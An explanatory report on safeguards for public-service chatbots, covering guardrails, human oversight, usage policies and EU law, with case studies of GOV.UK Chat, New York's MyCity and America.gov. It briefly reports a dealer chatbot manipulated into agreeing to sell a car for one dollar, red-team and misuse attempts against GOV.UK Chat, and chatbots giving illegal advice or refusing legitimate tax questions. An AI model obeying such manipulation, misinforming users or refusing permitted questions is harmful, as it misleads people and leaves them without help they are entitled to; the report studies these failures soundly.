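# Safeguards for chatbots in health, legal, education and public services

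## How safeguards fit into a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Older chatbots matched each question to a prewritten reply. Newer ones use a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes a new reply to each message. Hospitals, courts, advice charities, schools and governments now offer these newer chatbots to the public, partly because they can respond at any hour to questions nobody anticipated.

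The same freedom makes the replies hard to predict. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) describes how Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its website. The tribunal answered that customers have no reason to know that some parts of a website are more accurate than others. Organisations therefore put safeguards around the model to make bad replies rarer or limit their damage.

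A chatbot usually involves two organisations, a developer and a deployer. The developer is the company that makes the underlying language model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation, such as a clinic or a city, that offers its own users a chatbot built on that model. The developer trains the model and sets the terms on which others may use it. The deployer decides which questions the chatbot takes, which documents it draws on, how much people may use it and whether anybody reads the conversations. Few deployers can alter the model, so nearly all their safeguards are outside it.

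### The path of a message

Suppose a city runs a chatbot for housing advice, and a tenant asks, "My landlord wants me out by Friday. Do I have to go?" Safeguards can act at several points between that question and the reply. Stanley and Lettie, writing for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogued these safeguards in LILAC. They started from 52 incidents in which a chatbot's output had done harm or could have, and sorted 30 countermeasures, most of them by the phase of the conversation in which they apply. Models have changed much since 2024, but the order of the phases still applies.

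Safeguards begin with an access check before the user asks a question. The deployer may ask for a login, screen users by age or admit only its own patients or pupils. It may also limit the number of messages or the length of sessions. Stanley and Lettie warn that screening adds a chore and that people get round it. They suggest session limits for long conversations that may signal misuse. Their table of risks lists these limits beside emotional attachment and toxic content, but not beside false information or bad advice, which a chatbot can give in its first reply.

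The next step is an input check, often done by a guardrail. A guardrail is an automatic check, separate from the answer itself, that can block or change a question or an answer. A content filter is a guardrail that sorts text into harm categories, such as violence or self-harm, and blocks whatever scores above a set threshold. Other guardrails remove personal details to protect privacy, but this can remove something the answer needs, such as the district whose rules apply to the tenant.

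Scope restriction, a rule that the chatbot answers only certain kinds of question or only from certain sources, can also be applied to the user's input. The software may reject any question that is not about housing, or it may recognise a high-stakes question and return a text that a lawyer approved in advance. Stanley and Lettie favour prepared texts wherever a mistake could cause serious problems, though they concede that a deployer may find it hard to identify all such questions in advance.

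If the question passes, many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and the model writes an answer from them. The city would limit the search to its own housing pages. This would prevent some errors but not all of them. As the collection of documents grows, the search becomes less likely to find every relevant passage, and the model can still misstate the passages it receives.

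The model receives the passages together with the tenant's question and the deployer's standing instructions, often called the system prompt. The instructions might tell the model to use only the passages supplied and to leave individual cases to an adviser. They are easy to add, but they are a weak form of scope restriction because a model usually, but not always, follows them. In one of the LILAC incidents, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new car for one dollar after a user had steered it into agreeing with any statement.

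The model then drafts an answer, and an output check examines the draft before the tenant sees it. Microsoft's *Built-in Health Safeguards* gives an example from medicine. Content filtering covers both the question and the reply. Separate checks test whether the cited evidence exists and supports the answer, and look for invented clinical codes. The user then sees the answer with its source and a disclaimer. When a guardrail blocks a draft, Stanley and Lettie advise having the model try again, so that the user still gets a response. They are less supportive of disclaimers on websites, noting that controlled studies do not support the claim that these make people use a chatbot more responsibly.

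A person may review the draft at this point or step in later. The software keeps a log of the conversation, which anyone who wants to check an answer afterwards depends on. The log also contains people's private troubles, and Microsoft lets its customers have conversation logs deleted automatically after 1 to 180 days.

None of these layers is reliable alone. Stanley and Lettie borrow the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, layers its safeguards in this way. But the model overstates the protection when layers share a weakness. For example, if the search returns an outdated page, an output check that compares the answer with that page will let the mistake through.

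### Errors and refusals

Every automatic check makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item that the check flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. A stricter threshold reduces false negatives but blocks more legitimate questions, which is called over-blocking. Where harmful messages are rare, even a fairly accurate check can flag more harmless messages than harmful ones, which matters a good deal in schools.

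Accuracy figures normally leave out refusals, so evaluators also need the answer rate, which is the share of questions within scope that the chatbot answers. Suppose 100 tenants each ask the housing chatbot a question within its scope. A permissive version answers 95 and gets five wrong, while a cautious version answers 60 and gets one wrong. The cautious version has a lower error rate (under 2 percent of its answers, compared with about 5 percent), but it gives correct answers to only 59 people, compared with 90 for the permissive version. The choice between them depends on how harmful the wrong answers are and what happens to the 40 people the cautious version doesn't answer.

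Those 40 are easy to forget because a refusal looks safe. Suppose the landlord's notice is invalid. The tenant may lose the flat if a chatbot wrongly confirms the Friday deadline, but also if it declines to discuss legal matters and every advice office is closed until Monday. After a refusal, the tenant at least knows that the question is still open and can look for an answer elsewhere, though how much this helps depends on whether other advice is available.

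### When a person steps in

Human oversight covers several arrangements that differ in when a person acts, which determines what that person can still prevent.

| Form of oversight | When the person acts | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sending: a person approves or edits each message or decision | Before the user receives it | The wrong answer itself |
| Monitoring after sending: people read conversations and step in if needed | After the user has seen the answer | Harm from acting on the answer, if the correction arrives in time |
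| Sampled review: people check only a chosen share of conversations | Usually well afterwards | The same fault recurring for later users |
| Handoff: the chatbot passes the user to a person | When the user asks, or when a rule triggers it | Whatever has not yet gone wrong in that conversation |

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats the time before a system's output takes effect as the critical window for intervention. For an automated decision, such as refusing a benefit, that window closes when the decision is issued. The window is less clear-cut for a chatbot, because an answer takes effect when the user acts on it. A housing adviser can still correct a wrong answer if they read the conversation before the tenant acts on it. After that, they can only improve the chatbot for later tenants.

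But closer human oversight costs more, so Stanley and Lettie match the arrangements to the staff a deployer can afford: a few agents can serve as a fallback for handoff, a few experts can verify answers after users have received them, and only a full workforce can work on replies alongside the model. They cite CataractBot, a chatbot that answers at once and marks each reply as unverified until an expert has checked it. Users get answers quickly, but a wrong answer can mislead them before an expert checks it. With handoff, people who know they can reach a human may skip the chatbot altogether. A reviewer who sees every message can also grow complacent, so review can achieve what the top row of the table describes, but not reliably.

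### Duties from developers and from the law

A deployer can't choose freely among these arrangements, because the developer's terms set some of its duties. If it breaks those terms, it can lose access to the model.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The policies do not define "appropriate involvement", so a deployer has to judge whether a lawyer who reads conversations the next day would count. Nobody may imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. OpenAI also bars the automation of high-stakes actions without human review in areas including medicine, law, education and essential government services.

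As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to meaningfully review any high-risk recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and must hold a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The individual must also be told that AI produced the advice. The high-risk list covers advice on a person's legal rights, diagnosis and treatment (including mental health), and decisions about eligibility for public benefits. In education, it covers admissions and decisive exams but not ordinary tutoring, although products for minors must meet further conditions.

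Of the four forms of oversight, only review before sending meets that standard. A deployer without reviewers can still offer general information, which Anthropic exempts as long as the chatbot does not apply it to the individual's circumstances. The housing chatbot may explain how much notice the law requires, but without review it may not tell a tenant whether to leave on Friday. Scope restriction is so attractive to public bodies partly because it removes the need for reviewers. The drawback is that people in trouble tend to ask about their own case, which the restricted chatbot cannot advise on.

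Anthropic also waives prior review, where the law permits, for certain decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as granting a benefit. Granting a reduced amount does not qualify. This exemption makes sense if the concern is harm to the applicant, but public bodies are also accountable for wrong payments. Separately, every consumer-facing chatbot built on Anthropic's models must disclose that it is AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface.

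These terms protect developers as well as users. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, model makers use such clauses to shift liability onto users. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their rules do not replace legal requirements.

In the European Union, the main legal source is the AI Act, which defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A city that commissions a chatbot and runs it under the city's name is a deployer in the everyday sense, but it also appears to be a provider under this definition, even though another company made the model. If so, the city has a duty to disclose. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must design a chatbot so that people know from the start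 of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines for breaches of Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The Act's rules on human oversight are stricter, but they cover only "high-risk" systems and do not yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect that July and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law regulates. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so a chatbot that explains how to apply for a benefit is in a different position from one that helps decide who receives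 it. Human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidelines on classification.

Once the rules apply, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that they should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. Until the rules apply, any duty on a European deployer to put a qualified person between the model and the user comes from its contract with the developer or from other law,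 such as the rules of a profession, and not from the AI Act.

### What the person has to do

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, June 2026 guidelines from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh found that many existing guidelines recommend a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person should look for beyond factual slips and obvious bias. They wrote for officials who use chatbots in policymaking, where the danger is an answer that is defensible but frames the problem in one particular way. Their criticism also applies to chatbots that serve the public. For example, a reviewer who checks only that each sentence about notice periods is true could approve a reply that never mentions the tenant's right to challenge the notice.

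Oversight also fails for practical reasons. The TechDispatch paper lists assumptions that organisations make too readily, including that operators have the authority to decide and a workable way to override the system. Without these, the operator mainly serves to absorb the blame, an arrangement the researcher Madeleine Elish has called a "moral crumple zone". *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy profession's association, IAPP, describes a similar problem with paperwork, in which teams produce an organisation chart as proof of oversight when they need a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

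Helming and Marsh similarly propose that one named person own each piece of work a chatbot has influenced and that a different person check it. The owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed and what the owner accepted, doubted or changed. If the record is missing, the checker sends the work back. They propose this as a remedy for rubber-stamping, which is hard to detect from approvals alone, since a clinician who approves every draft unchanged may be reading closely or not at all.

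## GOV.UK Chat, which answers only from published guidance

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, relies on a restricted set of sources and automatic checks, as no member of staff sees its answers before the user does. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the GOV.UK website, built a first prototype in July 2023 and opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK phone app in March 2026. It explains official rules on subjects such as tax, benefits and driving, but does not decide claims or have access to anybody's records.

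A question to government often concerns several departments. A new parent may need guidance from the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department, and GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) promised one answer combining all three. The government also hopes the chatbot will reduce phone calls. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and that officials think the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries. The United States also has an official chatbot, America.gov (Washenko, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, 2026).

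### From 700,000 pages to one answer

Suppose a parent earning £99,000 is about to get a £1,000 rise and asks whether they will keep tax-free childcare, a government contribution to childcare costs. The answer the chatbot can give depends partly on choices GDS made long beforehand.

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. A filter uses each document's metadata, such as its type, to remove whole documents that are likely to contain personal data, along with some that do not suit a chatbot. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), GDS's parent department, estimated in the official transparency record of October 2025 that about 100,000 pages remained. At the public launch in May 2026, GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) gave the figure as 80,000 pages of guidance.

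Filtering by metadata means nobody has to read 700,000 pages, but it can remove a useful page along with the rest of its type, and the user gets no sign that the page exists. The chatbot also lacks the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, so ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, warned in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that it may not suit complex tax questions. Nor can it search other official websites or the services through which people claim benefits, according to GDS's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*.

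Software splits the remaining pages into passages and keeps the headings with each one, because a sentence about a £100,000 limit is of little use without the heading that names the scheme. When a department publishes or changes a page, the software updates the collection.

A program that uses no AI first checks the parent's question for text in the format of a phone number, an email address or a payment card number. If it finds any, it rejects the whole question and tells the user. This check is fast and predictable, but it works only for data with a fixed format. Names, illnesses and salaries have no fixed format, so the childcare question passes with the £99,000 salary still in it. DSIT expects the later check on the answer to stop most personal data that the first check misses, though by then the model has already processed it.

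Another check looks for attempts to misuse the system. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, this check is a separate call to a language model, which returns a pass or a fail.

According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the model then classifies what the user wants, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer, and picks a response from a predefined set. One response is to ask the user for clarification, which GDS added after ambiguous wording left some people without an answer in its first public pilot. The rule against advice is harder to apply, because the parent's actual question falls between a request for information ("What is the income limit?") and a request for advice ("Should I take the pay rise?").

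When guidance can answer a question, the software searches by meaning. It converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The parent can write "pay rise" and still find a page about "adjusted net income". A second ranking step gives more weight to some types of document, so that current guidance ranks above older material on the same subject.

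The model receives the best passages and is told to write only from them and to cite what it uses. Where GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and directs the user to the closest related guidance. GDS considers this better than guessing or refusing, although a partial answer helps only if the user can tell which part is missing.

Another call to the model checks the draft against rules on personal data, political rhetoric, advice, tone and general quality. If the draft passes, the user receives it with links to the pages it is based on. One answer can take four calls to a language model: the misuse check, the routing, the drafting and the final check.

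GDS keeps questions and answers from GOV.UK Chat for 12 months. After an answer is sent, automated monitoring flags possible problems for staff to examine, but answers are not reviewed before they reach the user.

### One output check or several

The final check dates from July 2024. Colleagues GDS had asked to attack the system had found problems that its developers did not think they could solve by giving the model better instructions. *Output guardrails* (2024), the developers' note on their response, compares three designs.

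The developers could have run a separate check for each rule. With six rules, the model would read every answer six times. Suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text, so each extra reading adds to the bill. It also counts towards the supplier's limit on calls per minute and can make the user wait longer. But separate checks would show the developers exactly which rule an answer had broken, and would let them choose a different model for each rule.

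A single combined check puts all the rules into one prompt and evaluates the answer once. The developers noted that this would be less transparent and that there was a risk such a complicated prompt would fail. They also considered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of good and bad answers. They expected this to be accurate, but it needed a large set of examples and repeated retraining.

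GDS chose the combined check partly because it had done well in tests and used fewer tokens and less time than separate checks. The pilot's deadline also influenced the choice. The developers dropped fine-tuning after some early experiments, accepting that they would have no proper comparison between it and the combined check.

They worried most about false positives and considered false negatives acceptable in a closed pilot. That makes sense for a small trial, but it is harder to defend once anyone with the app can ask about their tax. GDS's summary of its pilots does not include the check's false positive or false negative rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the balance between them has changed since.

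A deadline had favoured the combined check, but the developers kept it after the deadline passed. The April 2026 documentation still describes one check on the answer, but that check now returns the numbers of the rules the answer broke. This restores much of the transparency the developers gave up, without a separate check for each rule.

### Caps on access and the two pilots

OpenAI, whose models GDS used at the time, capped the number of calls per minute, which also affected how many people GDS could admit. *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024) describes the developers' simple plan for dealing with the cap. A user who hit the limit would see an error message, and GDS would ask OpenAI for a higher limit around the launch. In a sudden surge or a deliberate attack, staff would have to switch the chatbot off by hand, and GDS would quickly use up its prepaid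 allowance. The developers thought this unlikely because the pilot would admit only a set number of people, and they planned a better mechanism for a full public launch.

So the cap on users protected the budget and the service as well as the public. People joined the web pilot from a waiting list as capacity allowed, according to GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Markson's *DSIT ramps up GOV.UK AI Chatbot trial* (2024) put the limit at 15,000 people. Other deployers limit the number of questions instead. GDS published the results of both pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

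| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Began | November 2024 | 2025 |
| Where people found it | 30 business pages on GOV.UK | A test version of the app for Apple devices |
| Ceiling on users | 15,000 | 2,000, for four weeks |
| Actual users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Language model | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Answers that GDS reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |

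GDS raised GOV.UK Chat's accuracy from 76 percent in its earliest benchmark to 90 percent in its latest figure. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers together, and count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content that GOV.UK publishes. Many of the answers that failed were correct but covered only part of the question. GDS credits the improvement to both its own data scientists and better underlying models. Because the supplier changed during this period, the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

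GOV.UK Chat answers 88 percent of questions within scope. If 90 percent of those answers are accurate, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get one with something wrong or missing, and 12 get none. This assumes that the accuracy figure is a share of answers and not of questions, which seems right, since 88 answers cannot include 90 accurate ones. It also assumes that both figures describe the same version and the same mix of questions. GDS does not say whether a partial answer counts towards the 88 percent. The average also doesn't show which questions get the flawed answers. If complicated questions get them more often than simple ones, the parent near an income limit is less likely to get an accurate answer than somebody asking how to renew a passport.

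GDS also reported that 73 percent of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. It analysed only 45 responses, from 7 percent of the participants. The percentages fit 33 and 29 people, and either could easily be ten points out. Results were similar in 2023, when nearly 70 percent of several hundred invited users found the prototype useful and just under 65 percent were satisfied, but GDS considered that prototype not accurate enough for GOV.UK. Satisfaction therefore seems to be a poor guide to accuracy, since a user who has never heard of a condition won't notice when an answer leaves it out.

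During the pilots, GDS recorded 508 attempts to make the chatbot produce inappropriate or harmful material, about one for every 52 questions, and it says the guardrails blocked all of them. The count can include only attempts that GDS recognised. According to DSIT's record, outside security testers found the system resilient but could not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

### Checking first and answering later

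Users waited 10.7 seconds on average for an answer. GDS found this acceptable and quicker than searching the website, but satisfaction rose when it simulated faster replies. Part of the delay comes from GDS putting accuracy first and choosing more powerful models, which were slower at the time. The calls for checking and routing also add to the delay.

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the beginning while the model is still writing the rest, so the wait feels shorter. GDS tried this with users and they liked it. But the output check needs a finished draft. If the first sentence appears at once, the user has read it before the check begins, and blocking the answer afterwards means withdrawing something the user may already believe.

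GDS could check each sentence before releasing it, but this would multiply the calls and bring back the expense that the combined check avoided. Some faults would also be impossible to judge from one sentence alone. "You will keep your childcare support" may be fair if the next sentence gives the income limit, but misleading if no such sentence follows. GDS has said that streaming would require it to redesign some of its guardrails, and that this would be substantial work.

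### General chatbots on the same subjects

GDS says that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. The closest public evidence comes from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, which tested 11 general models, but not GOV.UK Chat, on questions about British government services.

For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions, each with an expected answer, from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. To make the questions sound natural, they drew on the way people ask for advice in online forums. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs. The tested models answered without searching the web, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

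To score each answer, another model splits it into separate claims and compares them with the facts in the expected answer. Precision (P) is the share of claims that the expected answer supports. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1. The score is 2PR/(P + R). If the expected answer has 10 facts and supports 16 of the chatbot's 20 claims, P is 0.8, R is 1 and the score is about 0.89.

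Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring highest. Most answers scored well, but every model also gave some bad ones. In the Open Data Institute's examples of bad answers, one model said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate, and another told a pregnant woman that she could claim a maternity grant in Scotland, where it is not available. The models also made 5 to 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained. When the researchers gave them three sample answers to imitate, six models wrote shorter answers, and five of those six became less accurate.

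These scores can't be compared directly with GDS's 90 percent. GDS marks a whole answer as accurate or not, while the benchmark gives partial credit. The benchmark's recall also counts supported claims regardless of which facts they cover. In the example above, the 16 supported claims could all elaborate on eight of the facts and omit the two that decide somebody's case, and the score would still be 0.89. The models have also improved since early 2026.

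Refusal rates are easier to compare. All but one of the models declined fewer than 1 percent of the questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12 percent of questions within its scope unanswered. Majithia and colleagues consider it dangerous that general models so rarely decline to answer, because people may trust a long, confident answer that is out of date. But people whom GOV.UK Chat turns away can ask a general chatbot next, and some surely do, so refusing to answer improves GDS's record more reliably than it protects them.

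### What testers found after the launch

GDS released the chatbot on 26 March 2026 but did not announce it until 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported the same performance as in the pilot. A question about tax-free childcare caused the first public dispute. According to *The model is not the service* (2026), by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, The Times reported that somebody had asked what would happen to this support if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

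Parents do lose the support once their expected adjusted net income, which can include more than salary, goes above £100,000. Somebody on exactly £100,000 keeps it, so the conclusion may have been right, but a little interest on savings would make it wrong. The tax expert Dan Neidle called the chatbot's tax answers misleading and said it seemed to be giving advice. DSIT disputed this in National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*, saying the responses were appropriate.

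DSIT's defence is hard to reconcile with GDS's own standard, which requires an answer to include all necessary details. The limit was surely a necessary detail, and an answer without it would probably count among the 9 flawed answers in the worked example. The safeguards were not well suited to catching the omission, because the reported answer was on topic, polite and free of personal data, and the question was not ambiguously worded. It lacked a fact about the user, and the chatbot would have had to know the rule to ask for that fact.

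The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) found similar gaps when it put common tax questions to the chatbot in May 2026, as reported in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot correctly handled a question about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. It wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, when the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Asked about a £33,000 pension, it replied that the pensioner need not repay the winter fuel payment, which is true only if total income stays within £35,000. The answer also suggested checking the threshold, but a hurried reader may stop at "No". LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90 percent but stressed that its sample was small.

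A reporter for Which?, the consumer organisation, had the opposite problem when asking how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The chatbot refused twice. On the third attempt the output check blocked the answer, with a message that it might be unclear or misleading, or might amount to professional advice. The reporter rephrased the question, as the message suggested, but still got no answer. In 2024 the developers had feared false positives of this kind, and the message was so broad that the reporter had little idea what to change.

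The refusals over inheritance tax and the wrong answer about the house both concern tax on passing on wealth, but the chatbot was stricter where it arguably mattered less. The reporter who got no reply knew to look elsewhere, while the person giving away a house received a confident answer that could lead to an unexpected tax bill. Whether a rule against advice applies depends mainly on how somebody phrases a question. "How do I reduce my tax?" sounds more like a request for advice than "Is tax due?", even though the amount of money at stake can be the same.

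GDS has been more cautious about language. Which? reports that the chatbot offers no translation because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations. This avoids translation errors but disadvantages people who read English poorly, who may also find the original guidance hardest to use.

### The user as the reviewer

GOV.UK Chat shows users which pages informed an answer and encourages them to check those pages. DSIT's transparency record describes this under human review. This is an odd use of the term, since a reviewer should know more than the person who needs the answer, or at least have time to look properly.

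The links help people reach the right page, which is often the hard part, and a user who compares the answer with that page can catch a plain contradiction. Omissions are harder to catch because the user has to read the whole page to find what the answer left out, and by then the chatbot has saved little time.

GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that in early tests some people believed an answer drawn from GOV.UK could not be wrong, and others believed they would spot any mistake. GDS tried a warning on the start page and then a separate warning page, but neither worked well enough. It then put the warnings into the conversation, one message at a time, and asked users to confirm that they understood. After that change, just under 80 percent of research participants knew that answers could be inaccurate. For the app, GDS cut the introduction to three screens, one of which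 carries the warning (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

GOV.UK Chat's warnings also leave its users with more of the legal risk. Taxpayers who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty. Which? explains that HMRC may have to stand by its own incorrect advice only where relying on that advice was reasonable and enforcing the law would be seriously unfair. Which? thinks this defence would rarely succeed, because the chatbot keeps telling people to check its answers. Air Canada lost its case partly because its customer had no reason to doubt the website, whereas GOV.UK Chat's warnings give users a reason to doubt its answers.

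An adviser could ask the parent about savings interest, or look up the pensioner's total income. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to someone with access to their details, but GOV.UK Chat could not connect them. GDS plans to let the chatbot hand users over to departments in the longer term. In March 2026, GDS also intended to start testing the chatbot on the main website later that year. By August the chatbot was still an experimental feature of the app, and GDS's next priority was to help people with little experience of AI ask their first question. The government promised in *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026) that its helplines would stay open. ICAEW found it unclear whether the government sees the chatbot as an addition to the helplines or an eventual replacement.

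## Warnings and official sources in MyCity and America.gov

GOV.UK Chat links to its sources and warns users about mistakes, but it also checks every draft answer before sending it. Two American government chatbots show more clearly what warnings and official sources do on their own. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and the city responded by strengthening its warning and promising to fix the chatbot. America.gov, which the White House launched in September 2026, is advertised as answering only from official government sources.

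### Illegal advice from a city website

New York launched the chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI technology, for small business owners in autumn 2023. It was part of MyCity, a city portal for benefits, business and jobs services, run by the Office of Technology and Innovation. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* reports that the chatbot was meant to give reliable information directly from the city's own websites, so it too had official sources.

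In March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, asked the MyCity chatbot questions that a business owner might ask. THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom that co-published the findings, reported wrong answers on housing policy, labour law and consumer rights. According to the chatbot, landlords need not accept tenants who pay with rental assistance. Quartz compared this with the city's own website, which lists such discrimination as illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The chatbot also answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020.

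All three answers permitted something the law forbids, and people seldom check an answer they were hoping for. An owner who acts on one of them may be fined, but doing so first harms someone else, such as a tenant whom the landlord rejects or a customer without a bank card.

The rental assistance answer also shows that using official sources does not guarantee a correct answer. The city had published the correct rule on its website, but its chatbot contradicted it. Either the search or the model may have been at fault.

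### What a warning can do

The city left the chatbot online, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the Office of Technology and Innovation, defended it by pointing to the notices on the site. These described the chatbot as a pilot for business questions only, mentioned the risks and encouraged users to check its answers against the links it provided. After the investigation, the city strengthened its warning, advising visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

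Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, admitted that the chatbot had problems but argued that it needed real-world use to improve. He promised to fix it and to have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His argument has some merit, because no test covers every question the public will ask, and closing the chatbot would also have removed its correct answers. But a city can learn from real use without offering the chatbot to everybody, as the British government did when it capped the number of people in its pilots.

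The warning had a more basic weakness: it applied equally to every answer. If 10 of every 100 answers are wrong and all 100 carry the same warning, a business owner learns that some are wrong but not which ones, and has to check all 100 to find them.

A warning can still help somebody decide whether to check at all. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of checking. If *p* is 0.1 and a mistake would bring a fine of $1,000, the expected loss is $100, so it makes sense to spend half an hour on the city's website. An owner who assumed that a government chatbot was always right would have set *p* near zero and skipped the check. A warning that corrects this assumption does some good, provided the owner reads it and believes it.

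But the owner's *L* covers only the owner's loss, not that of the tenant who has to keep looking for a flat. The tenant never saw the warning and could not have checked the answer. A warning to users is therefore a poor safeguard where the harm falls on other people, even if every user responds to it sensibly.

A warning shown only on doubtful answers would be more useful than a general notice. Suppose a guardrail flagged 20 of the 100 answers, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The owner would have only 20 answers to check, but might trust the 2 unflagged wrong answers more because they had no warning. Such a warning is much harder to build because the software needs a way to detect its own likely mistakes. A general notice takes a few minutes to write, which may be why it is so common.

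Under the new wording, a business owner who followed the warning strictly also could not have relied on the chatbot for much of what the city had built it to do, because whether a landlord must accept a tenant and whether a shop must take cash are legal questions.

### The cost of MyCity and the decision to close it

Reporters who ask a chatbot a few questions can prove that it makes serious mistakes, but not how often it makes them. The New York City Comptroller's later and broader *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* was at least as critical, concluding that the chatbot appeared unable to provide accurate or consistent information. This inconsistency makes the warning harder to follow, because the easiest way to check an answer is to ask the question again, and that is of little use if the second answer may differ for no good reason.

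Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, decided in January 2026 to close the chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that Mamdani called it unusable, put its cost at around half a million dollars and said that ending it would help close a budget gap. The city had spent nearly $600,000 on building the chatbot's foundations. When The Markup reported the decision, nearly two years after the first investigation, the city had not set a date for removing the chatbot.

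The Comptroller found that the city had spent $100 million on MyCity, which largely redirected people to existing city websites, and that the technology office had asked for another $81 million in the 2026 budget. The chatbot's foundations cost less than 1 percent of that $100 million, so closing it will do little for the city's finances. Its unreliability was a much better reason to close it.

### America.gov's first two days

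The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 and wants it to become the main portal for federal services, but at launch the site could only answer questions. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that President Trump presented it as a replacement for searching tens of thousands of government websites and more than 10,000 forms. Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok supply the language models. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources". This scope restriction is much like GOV.UK Chat's, but the administration has disclosed far less about how it works.

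The restriction soon led the chatbot to contradict Trump, which the administration can hardly have wanted. Trump had said that grocery prices had "come way down", but the chatbot replied, citing Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, that they had not fallen sharply since January 2025. It also rejected his claim that Americans pay the lowest drug prices in the world. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) describes similar tests by the Associated Press. Asked about climate change, which Trump has called a hoax, the chatbot cited federal science pages that attribute recent warming largely to human emissions. On the 2020 election, it said that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome.

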